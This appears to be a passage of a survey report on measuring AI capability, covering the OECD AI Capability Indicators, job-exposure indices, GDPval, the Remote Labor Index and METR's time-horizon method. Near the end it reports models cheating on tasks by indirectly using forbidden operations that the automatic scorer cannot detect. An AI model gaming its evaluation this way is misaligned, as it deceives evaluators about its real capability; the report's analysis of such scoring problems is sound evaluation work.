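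GPT-5's profile gives evidence both for and against the categories. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. A person could have those scores only after an injury or illness, because people gain knowledge by storing memories. A language model acquires its knowledge in training and then stops learning, so "long-term memory" combines two processes that are separate in the model.

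GPT-4 had a smaller oddity of the same kind, earning 2 of the 3 points for reading comprehension but none for recognizing and handling letters, which children usually learn first. The model receives text in chunks called tokens, so most words don't reach it as individual letters. For this reason, DeepMind's researchers made text perception a separate category in their taxonomy, although people have no direct equivalent. They expect AI systems to develop other abilities that don't fit the taxonomy, and think some human abilities may not matter for machines.

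A test can also measure different things in people and in models. Vocabulary is a good sign of general ability in people partly because those who learn quickly pick up more words from the same conversations and books. A model trained on much of the internet can define nearly any word, but its vocabulary is a poor measure of how fast it learns.

CHC theory doesn't determine a single set of domains either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. Under its formula, a chatbot without a body would score only 50% even if it were perfect in the four cognitive domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues to two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither. These choices suit different purposes, but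 they mean that a total score isn't authoritative just because it is based on CHC theory.

Researchers could test directly whether the categories describe real units in language models. If attention is such a unit, scores on different attention tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on reasoning tests, across models of similar size. Training that improves attention should also improve performance on the tasks that are supposed to depend on it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that researchers still need to establish how the faculties relate to performance in real work.

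ADeLe offers the best evidence so far that categories of this kind are useful. Its scales also draw on psychology, and they predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than methods without such categories. This supports using human abilities to describe what a task requires, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens inside a model. If a system with a low attention score misses a clause in a contract, its developers can reasonably suspect poor attention, but they would still need to check whether the model overlooked the clause or misunderstood it.

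## Comparing AI with the skills that jobs require

A description of AI's abilities is more useful to a government if it can also describe the abilities that jobs require, because officials can then compare the two. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, built its AI Capability Indicators to allow this comparison and released a beta version in June 2025. The indicators cover nine abilities and are separate from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems.

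Economists usually study automation task by task. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* objects that a modern economy has thousands of tasks and that a single task often requires several abilities, which AI has to different degrees. A short list of abilities is easier to track. Human abilities also change slowly, so scales based on them should outlast most benchmarks.

### Nine scales of five levels

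A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. On each scale, level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes all aspects of the human ability. The experts used formal tests where they could find them and otherwise relied on competitions, analyses of individual systems and their own judgement.

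The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best AI of November 2024 as follows:

| Ability | Level | Leading systems | Main obstacles to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | language models such as GPT-4o | weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's AIBO robot | GPT-4o has no body and perceives little; AIBO solves only basic problems |
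| Problem solving | 2 | symbolic programs, which follow explicit logical rules | problems stated in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | adapting to context, assessing its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | language models | using unfamiliar information, judging what they know |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models | learning step by step from interaction |
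| Vision | 3 | specialized vision systems | large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | robotic arms in factories | cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots, industrial automation | tasks with many steps, working with people |

The OECD rates the best system for each ability, so no single machine has this profile. Language models on their own got 3 for language and for knowledge, 2 for social interaction, creativity and metacognition, and only 1 for problem solving. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in games but can't write text.

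The evidence behind the OECD's ratings varies a lot. Vision and creativity are both rated 3, but the rating for vision is much better supported. The OECD's experts sampled 120 vision applications from a database of more than 600 and found only three at level 4, whereas creativity had no comprehensive benchmark. For knowledge, learning and memory, they mainly examined how systems are designed.

A rating of 3 also doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved when the scales were designed, and the upper levels describe what remained, so ratings of 2 and 3 were nearly inevitable. The distance between levels isn't fixed, and some scales compare AI with average people while others compare it with experts.

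The rule for awarding a level differs between chapters. One requires a system to reliably have "most aspects" of the level, while another says a rated level means AI can simulate all of them. Language models received their 3 for language under the looser rule, even though they invent facts.

### The language scale

Six things rise together on the language scale: grasp of meaning, the forms of input and output, the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. The OECD describes the levels like this:

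| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Forms and languages | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches keywords, with no knowledge of the world | text in one language | rules written by people | keyword search |
| 2 | writes grammatically, with basic problem solving | two forms, such as text and speech, in major languages | improvements need retraining | analysing grammar |
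| 3 | gets meaning right reliably, with some logic and social reasoning | most forms, a variety of languages | fine-tuning (further training) after the main training | scoring essays |
| 4 | interprets context, using knowledge on the scale of the web | all forms, including less common languages | continuous, without major redesign | dialogue |
| 5 | handles style, tone and humour, with critical thinking | any language, learned quickly from little data | lifelong, with no separate training periods | describing videos, structured reasoning |

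Apple's voice assistant Siri is at the low end of level 2, and the language model behind ChatGPT was at the bottom of level 3. Systems rarely fit a single level. ChatGPT's main activity is dialogue, a typical level 4 task, but its learning was at level 3 because developers had to retrain or fine-tune it. A future model could write superb comedy in every major language and still fall short of level 5 because it stopped learning after its release.

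This makes a change of level hard to interpret. If a developer gives a level 3 model a way to learn continuously, its rating might rise to 4 without its translations improving. Anyone choosing a translation system would need the six separate judgements, which the overall level doesn't provide.

### Problem solving and the limits of one number

The problem-solving scale combines how people state a problem with how hard it is to solve. If a delivery firm's vans keep arriving late, a level 1 system can find a schedule if somebody supplies the routes, loads and time limits in exact form. A level 2 system can also reason about how the situation may develop, such as where queues will build up, as long as the description uses standard technical concepts.

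A level 3 system could start from the dispatcher's account in everyday language. A level 4 system might notice from the drivers' conversations that a new loading rule was causing the delays, although nobody had described this as the problem. Level 5 adds problems that span several fields and involve complicated human relationships.

The OECD judged language models' communication to be at level 3, because they could work from ordinary language, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. In the delivery firm, a language model could understand the dispatcher's request but still produce a schedule that assigns one van to two places at the same time.

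The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives language models an overall rating of 1, which hides how easily people can explain problems to them. A 3 would hide how often they fail. Averaging the two ratings gives 2, the same as symbolic planning programs, which have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Those programs schedule better than people but can't understand what a dispatcher tells them. A manager who had separate ratings for understanding problems and solving them could pair the two programs, using the language model to translate the problem for the planner.

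### Ratings from 2024, systems from 2026

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have revised the scales or ratings by mid-year. In June, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* listed a new measure of jobs but no new ratings. In July, the OECD still called the indicators beta and promised a first full version. The ratings therefore describe GPT-4o and other systems from 2024, and leave out even the reasoning models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3.

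Some of the OECD's ratings of AI probably no longer hold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, beat the median human finisher on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. This resembles the OECD's example of level 3 metacognition, in which a robot tries different ways to work an unfamiliar door handle.

Astra's result is fairly strong evidence that a rating of 2 is now too low for metacognition, and that a rating of 1 is too low for problem solving by language models. It doesn't establish a 3 on either scale, since the OECD requires reliable performance and puzzle games are only one setting. It also provides little evidence about the robots, whose ratings depend on physical skills.

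### From benchmark to job

Researchers link benchmarks to jobs by inferring an ability from test results, working out which abilities a task needs, and combining tasks into occupations. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* sets out a method in which job experts first judge what level of each ability a sample of tasks requires. Researchers then use AI and statistical inference to extend those judgements to the other tasks in O\*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations, and in its European counterpart. Finally, they subtract AI's level from the required level.

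The OECD illustrates the method with teaching. One of a teacher's tasks in O\*NET is to adapt methods and materials to students' needs and interests. Its experts tentatively judged that this needs level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving:

| Ability | Level required | Best AI, November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
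| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A simple way to add these up, used here only as an illustration, is

$$G = \sum_k \max(0,\; r_k - a_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the required level of ability $k$ and $a_k$ is AI's level. The total is $2 + 3 + 2 = 7$. For a language model alone it is 8, because its problem solving was at level 1. The zero in the formula stops a surplus of one ability from making up for a lack of another, so better grammar can't compensate for failing to notice that a child is upset.

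Teachers also mark essays, a typical level 3 task on the language scale. The language gap for that task was already zero. A single figure for the whole occupation would hide the most likely change, in which AI takes over some of the marking and teachers keep the work that depends on knowing their students.

Each link requires an assumption:

- **From benchmark to ability:** a good result reflects the ability and not familiarity with the test. Where no test exists, the experts' judgement has to be right.
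- **From ability to task:** a machine needs the same abilities as a person, and one system can combine them. A dishwasher cleans plates without anything like a human hand, so the required level can be too high. The gap can also be too small, because the ratings come from different machines that may not work together.
- **From task to job:** the listed tasks make up the job, and people can divide them without losing much. The American lists must also fit jobs in other countries.

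The European Commission's AI Watch project took a similar approach with its AIcollaboratory, a platform that collects AI systems' benchmark results and organizes them by task and ability. A related paper, *Measuring the Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), connected 328 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities and those abilities to 59 kinds of work task. Linking benchmarks to tasks through abilities lets researchers estimate exposure for a task that no AI product yet addresses.

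Tolan and colleagues measured how much research activity surrounded each benchmark, not how well systems scored on it. They had to assume that busy areas of research are the ones where AI will affect work. But researchers may also crowd into an area because progress there is slow, so research activity is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of performance.

### Why rankings of exposed jobs disagree

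In May 2026 the OECD used its indicators to compare AI with occupations in an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means that AI's capabilities are close to what the job requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports a gap of 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, and 2.6 for sales. Education and law both had a gap of 5.8, and community and social service had the largest, 6.4. Chief executives were among the best protected.

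Another OECD report gives nearly the opposite order. It lists chief executives and managers among the most exposed workers and food preparation workers among the least, according to CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá*.

The two rankings can both be right if they measure different things. Many exposure measures estimate how much a job uses the abilities in which AI is advancing. Seamans (2024) describes one that links 10 AI applications, such as language modelling, to 52 human abilities and then to 800 occupations. The links between applications and abilities come from crowdsourced judgements, and the weights of the abilities in each job come from O\*NET.

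Suppose AI's progress is 0.8 in language, 0.3 in social interaction and 0.2 in manipulation. A chief executive's work is 60% language and 40% social interaction, while a kitchen worker's is 20% language and 80% manipulation. Their exposure scores are

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

so the executive is more exposed. Now suppose the executive needs level 5 in both abilities, and the kitchen worker needs level 2 in language and level 3 in manipulation. With the OECD's ratings for AI, the executive's gap is 5 and the kitchen worker's is 1. AI touches more of the executive's work but is much further from doing all of it.

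The exposure score is more helpful for deciding whom to train in using AI. The gap is better for finding jobs that AI might do without the worker, but it depends heavily on the ratings. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, business, finance and parts of management. If the 2024 ratings are now a level too low, the published index already understates the exposure of those occupations.

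*Execution and Evaluation*, a paper from July 2026, is more open about scores going out of date, because it ties each one to the best models on the scoring date. It scores tasks directly, rather than through the abilities they require, from 0 if AI can't do the task as stated to 100 if AI can do it from start to finish. It hides the occupation's title so that a job's prestige can't influence the score, and separately records how much of the task is doing work and how much is evaluating it. However, people who rated the same tasks used the scale in substantially different ways.

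None of these measures predicts unemployment. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD itself rejects using its measure that way, because unemployment also depends on costs, regulation and how organizations respond. *Workers’ exposure to AI* adds that exposure measures don't show whether automation would be profitable. The earlier *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* adapted the measure that Seamans helped develop to 23 OECD countries and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. Among occupations with heavy computer use, employment grew faster in those more exposed to AI.

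### Testing AI on paid work

Researchers can avoid most of these links by testing AI on the work itself. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. A model might have to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan.

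Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results, at 47.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

That is a large improvement, but a model that is only as good as the expert can score above 50%, because the measure counts ties in the model's favor. If graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties and the model and the expert each win half of the rest, the model scores 60%. Graders also disagree with each other, and in OpenAI's first study two human graders gave the same verdict only about 71% of the time.

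GDPval is good evidence that models can produce professional documents once somebody has defined the task and gathered the files, but that preparation is much of a real job. GDPval mainly tests work like writing a legal brief, which may take a lawyer an afternoon after a week spent finding out what the client wants.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the instructions, input files and finished work for the projects, which had taken them about 29 hours each on average. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

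The best system in the first results, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Early in 2026 the best published scores were still below 5%. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

In two tests within about a month of each other, AI came close to parity with professionals in one and failed nearly every project in the other. The results differ largely because the tests used different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks took people about seven hours on average and mostly involve producing documents, while many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models. Neither set is a random sample of work in the economy, and neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI can do.

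The freelance score also gives no credit for partly finished projects. An agent that completes 90% of every project scores 0%, although a client might pay someone to finish the rest. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development in computer science, records partial success in more detail. For each run, it lists the measures on which the agent beat a human reference solution and how far the final score was above or below the reference. A similar breakdown of freelance projects would help employers decide which parts to delegate to agents.

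### Ready for use, and used

An AI system can pass a test and still be far from a product that a business can depend on. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues from AI Watch measure that distance with *technology readiness levels*, a scale that NASA developed for space technology. Levels 1 to 3 run from basic principles to a proof of concept. At level 4 the technology works in a laboratory, and at levels 5 and 6 engineers validate and then demonstrate it in realistic conditions. Level 7 is a prototype in the setting where it will be used, level 8 is a complete and approved system, and level 9 is a system that has been shown to work in normal use.

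Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that a technology's readiness usually falls as its generality rises. A robot vacuum cleaner is at readiness level 9 for cleaning floors, since millions of households use one, but a robot that could tidy and clean any home would be close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers therefore plot readiness against generality for each technology. A steep fall in the line means that companies have dependable products only for narrow uses, while a high, flat line would mean that the technology is both general and ready.

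This chart shows two kinds of progress that people can confuse when reading a benchmark score. Engineers can make an existing narrow product more dependable, or researchers can extend a technology to a wider range of tasks in the laboratory. Language models are harder to place on the chart because one model has many uses, and readiness depends on the whole system and what it is used for. A model may be at level 9 for drafting emails that people check, and at level 6 for keeping a company's accounts unsupervised.

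Even finished AI products spread slowly. CIOtrends reports that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI in OECD countries rose from 7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) puts the share at 52% among firms with at least 250 employees. Smaller firms had access to the same technology but face problems with cost, infrastructure and skills. Half of the small and medium-sized firms that don't use generative AI say a lack of skills is a direct reason.

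Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a matching rise in output either. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

One plausible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose it accounts for 36% of the time behind each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The time per release falls to

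$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, so a team can make about 30% more releases. Design, review and testing still take as long as before, and they limit the gain however fast the coding becomes. This calculation happens to match the finding but doesn't explain it. The extra code may also have been less useful, or programmers may have split the same work into more pieces. The downloads suggest a further limit, since developers can release more programs without anybody wanting more of them.

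## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Models did far better on GDPval's documents than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which take people about four times as long. The tests differ in other ways too, but length is a convenient measure because people can time almost any task. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons put a model that can barely pick the right filename from a list on the same scale as one that can write a working program over several hours.

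### Experts with a time limit

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed an early version of this idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets only time *t* per task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at answering trivia questions, recognizing objects, and guessing what happens if you push a string. A one-minute AGI would also have to beat them at answering questions about short passages of text. A one-month AGI would outperform people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

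This gives AGI a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no test, but like DeepMind's levels, it still needs an agreed list of tasks. The time limit is also less strict than it looks, because even a one-second task can require years of practice. For example, a radiologist can glance at a scan for one second and draw on experience that others lack, so the same task can be very hard for them.

METR's time horizon resembles Ngo's test for AGI but is narrower. It covers mainly software and research tasks, and it doesn't require the system to outperform people. Suppose experts given an hour succeed at 90% of a set of one-hour tasks, and a model succeeds at 60%. The model's 50% time horizon on those tasks is longer than an hour, but it fails Ngo's test for a one-hour AGI because the experts do better.

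### Timing people, then testing models

METR published its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST provided 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench provided seven research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks are single steps in a programmer's work that take at most 30 seconds. METR wrote these to measure old models such as GPT-2, which fail at everything longer.

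| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick the shell script out of four filenames |
| 1 minute | look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | infer the rules for converting some data from examples, and write a script that applies them |
| 8 hours | write custom graphics-processor code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

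The human times come from more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and on HCAST it paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no timed attempts to use, so its researchers estimated the length.

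Each model then attempts each task about eight times, inside software that lets it run code and see the results. A program scores the attempts. Where a task allows partial credit, METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts anything below it as a failure. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Nine versions of a crossword puzzle, for example, together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

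Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b\,(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ is how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The method borrows from item response theory, but it takes a task's difficulty directly from the time humans need to complete it.

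### Working through one model

On its original set of tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to recover the slope. Putting $p = 0.8$ and $t = 27$ into the formula gives

$$b = \frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{\log_2(289/27)} = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.41$$

A 16-hour task is 960 minutes, or about 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so

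$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.41 \times 1.73}} \approx 0.33$$

Based on the fitted curve, Opus 4.5 should finish about a third of 16-hour tasks, though this figure is calculated rather than measured. METR had few tasks of that length, and a curve fitted mostly to shorter ones can easily be wrong for longer ones.

Another curve can pass through the same 50% point and give very different answers elsewhere. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then halve with every additional 289 minutes, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. These are the two predictions for Opus 4.5:

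| Length of task for a person | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. METR reads its 27 minutes off its own fitted curve, so this isn't a clean test of the two statistical models. But if the risk of failure per minute were the same for every task, the fitted curve would probably be steeper. It is likely so flat because tasks of equal length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. Ord notes that AI models fail at some simple spatial problems that people solve in very little time, but quickly finish other work that would take people a long time. Mixing such tasks together lowers the success rate on short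 tasks and raises it on long ones.

Neither column is reliable at 40 hours. For someone deciding whether to give an agent a week-long project, one curve predicts a 22% chance of success and the other predicts almost none.

### Not how long a model can work alone

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work by itself for that long. The model might finish such a task in 20 minutes, or run unattended for two days and produce nothing useful. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks new results, explains this distinction, as does *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, before it uses the figures.

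A horizon isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it roughly that way. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, but it completed some tasks that take people more than four hours and failed at some much shorter ones.

A time horizon of eight hours does not mean that an AI matches a person who has eight hours to spend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, and got a human horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more. Even so, the chart does not show a number of hours at which AI overtakes people.

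### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons for several of the models below. The figure for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the one for Opus 4.5 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR.)

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
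| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

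Growth this steady is easiest to describe by its *doubling time*, which METR finds by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. That is the source of the often-quoted "seven months". In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and the same procedure gave several other answers:

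| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of starting date. Horizons have grown faster since about 2024, so a line that starts in 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that companies may have caused the acceleration by training models with reinforcement learning to carry out long sequences of actions. The failures they examined are consistent with this explanation. In 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two of 32. The faster growth might be temporary if the companies made the easiest improvements first.

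The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2024, moving from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 cut it from 109 days to 89. A line fitted to a short period depends heavily on its last few points. Going from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 14 months implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months, but the figure would be 4.7 months if Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval and 2.1 if it were at the top. METR's line uses more than two models, so it is steadier, but the 89-day estimate still deserves much less confidence than the 207-day one. The claim that growth sped up after 2024 is safer than any particular figure for the new rate.

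### The measurement ceiling

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually passes, to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It has been running out of tasks that models usually fail. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new suite was already nearly saturated.

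Near the ceiling, small changes in the number of tasks solved produce large changes in the estimated horizon. In a rough calculation, a model whose curve is as flat as that of Opus 4.5 attempts 30 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. If it solves 18 of them, or 60%, the formula puts its 50% horizon at about 32 hours. Solving 21 raises the horizon to 67 hours, and solving 24 raises it to 167 hours. The six extra successes behind this fivefold increase could come from a few lucky runs or badly written tasks.

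For this reason, METR's staff have told people not to take the latest figures literally. Lee quotes one of them, David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Small decisions in the analysis also affect these figures more. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and hardly affected those of older models.

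GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme case so far. In June 2026 METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, and said that the figures weren't robust. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as set. For instance, one RE-Bench problem requires building a language model without certain standard operations, and the models being tested sometimes use those operations indirectly, in ways the automatic scorer can't detect.

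Counting runs in which a model cheated as failures lowers its time horizon, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out usually gives a result in between. None of these choices is clearly right. Counting them as failures may understate the model's capability, since it might have been able to do the work honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it didn't do. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, an increase in the horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours corresponds to a rise in the success rate on 16-hour tasks from about 45% to 84%, which is a big difference but much smaller than the 24-fold difference in hours suggests.

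METR's latest response is to add harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks raise the limit on what can be measured, but timing people on them is expensive. Paying five people to attempt a 100-hour task uses 500 hours, about a fifth of the total in the original human data.

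### How good are the human times?

Human completion times are also least certain for long tasks. Cotra says METR has to estimate these times more often than it measures them. METR counts only successful attempts, which may select for the fastest and most skilled people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this could make long tasks look shorter than they are, because people failed more than half of their attempts at many of these tasks.

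There is also a bias in the other direction, because the people METR hired were new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. METR gave some real problems from one of its own software projects to both its contractors and the people who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed at it in all 30 attempts. Overall, the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, so an AI's horizon is probably best understood in terms of how long tasks take a capable person who is new to the project.

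Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample of people is tiny and biased, and that METR was less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks are. Kwa and colleagues do say that most of the people had attended highly ranked universities and were probably more skilled than average software engineers. Witkin's criticism is a good reason to distrust the horizons' lengths in hours, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the horizon would still double at the same rate.

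A reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The reanalysis couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

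A further problem is that each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans, without assuming a straight-line relation. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

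The way people spend their time on short tasks may explain the flat stretch. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So a 12-minute task may contain hardly more real work than a 6-minute one.

The chart probably exaggerates the growth from GPT-4, with a time horizon of 4 minutes, to o1, with one of 40, because most of that growth fell in the easy, flat stretch. That stretch can't explain the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which took place entirely above it.

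### Beyond software

A horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor guide to other work because horizons differ across fields. Kwa and colleagues found signs that they can differ by a large factor. METR followed up in July 2025 with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied the idea to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer, and warned that much of the data was less robust than in the original study.

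Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR used a method that works with less detailed data. Such data can leave a model's horizon undetermined. For example, suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of ten minutes, but if it scores 80%, its horizon depends on the slope $b$, which nobody has measured. The horizon is about 104 minutes if $b = 0.41$ and 50 minutes if $b = 0.6$.

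How closely a task's length tracks its difficulty also varies by field. A two-hour drive isn't much harder than a ten-minute one. It mostly gives the car more chances to fail, so Ord's constant failure rate describes it well. A two-hour proof is usually harder than a ten-minute one, because the mathematician has to find an idea as well as avoid mistakes for longer. A self-driving car and a mathematics program could therefore have equal time horizons but very different abilities.

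Governments have taken most interest in the measure for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, tracks time horizons on cyber tasks, and in May 2026 recent models were above its earlier trend. This supports METR's finding of rapid growth, but the two results aren't fully independent. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, and that most of them were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, which AI companies specifically train their models to do. Progress could therefore be slower outside the areas the companies already concentrate on, though the post doesn't accuse them of targeting METR's chart.

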